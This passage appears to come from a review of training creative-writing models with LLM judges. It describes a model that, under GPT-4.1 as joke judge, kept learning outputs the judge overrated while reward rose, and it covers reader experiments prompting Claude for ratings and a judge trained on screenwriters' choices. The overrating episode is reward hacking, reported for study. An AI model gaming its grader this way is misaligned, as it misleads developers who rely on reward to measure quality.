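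Each change to the prompt removed one fault, but the model then learned to produce something else that GPT-4.1 overrated. The reward rose steadily in both runs with a revised prompt, so these problems were not visible in the reward curves. The post has no SFT baseline or panel of readers, and the main evidence that the jokes were poor is the author's reaction.

Readers of the post suggested better ways to get ratings. One asked Claude to rate the final joke and got 6 out of 10. When the reader added that Claude should be completely honest because it would see both good and bad jokes, it gave the joke 3 and criticised it accurately. Another reader tried a similar prompt, and Claude pointed out that the joke was disjointed but still gave it 7. A third suggestion was to average the scores of three different models, but averaging did not bring the judges' scores closer to people's in the ratings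 that Mukherjee and colleagues studied.

Li and colleagues trained their judge on human choices rather than a model's. They acknowledge that it reflects the preferences of its particular annotators and may miss other aesthetic or cultural views. The annotators were screenwriters, so the judge may favor what works in a script over what works in prose. A developer could test for this by having several groups of readers rate the same stories and comparing the gain over SFT in each group.
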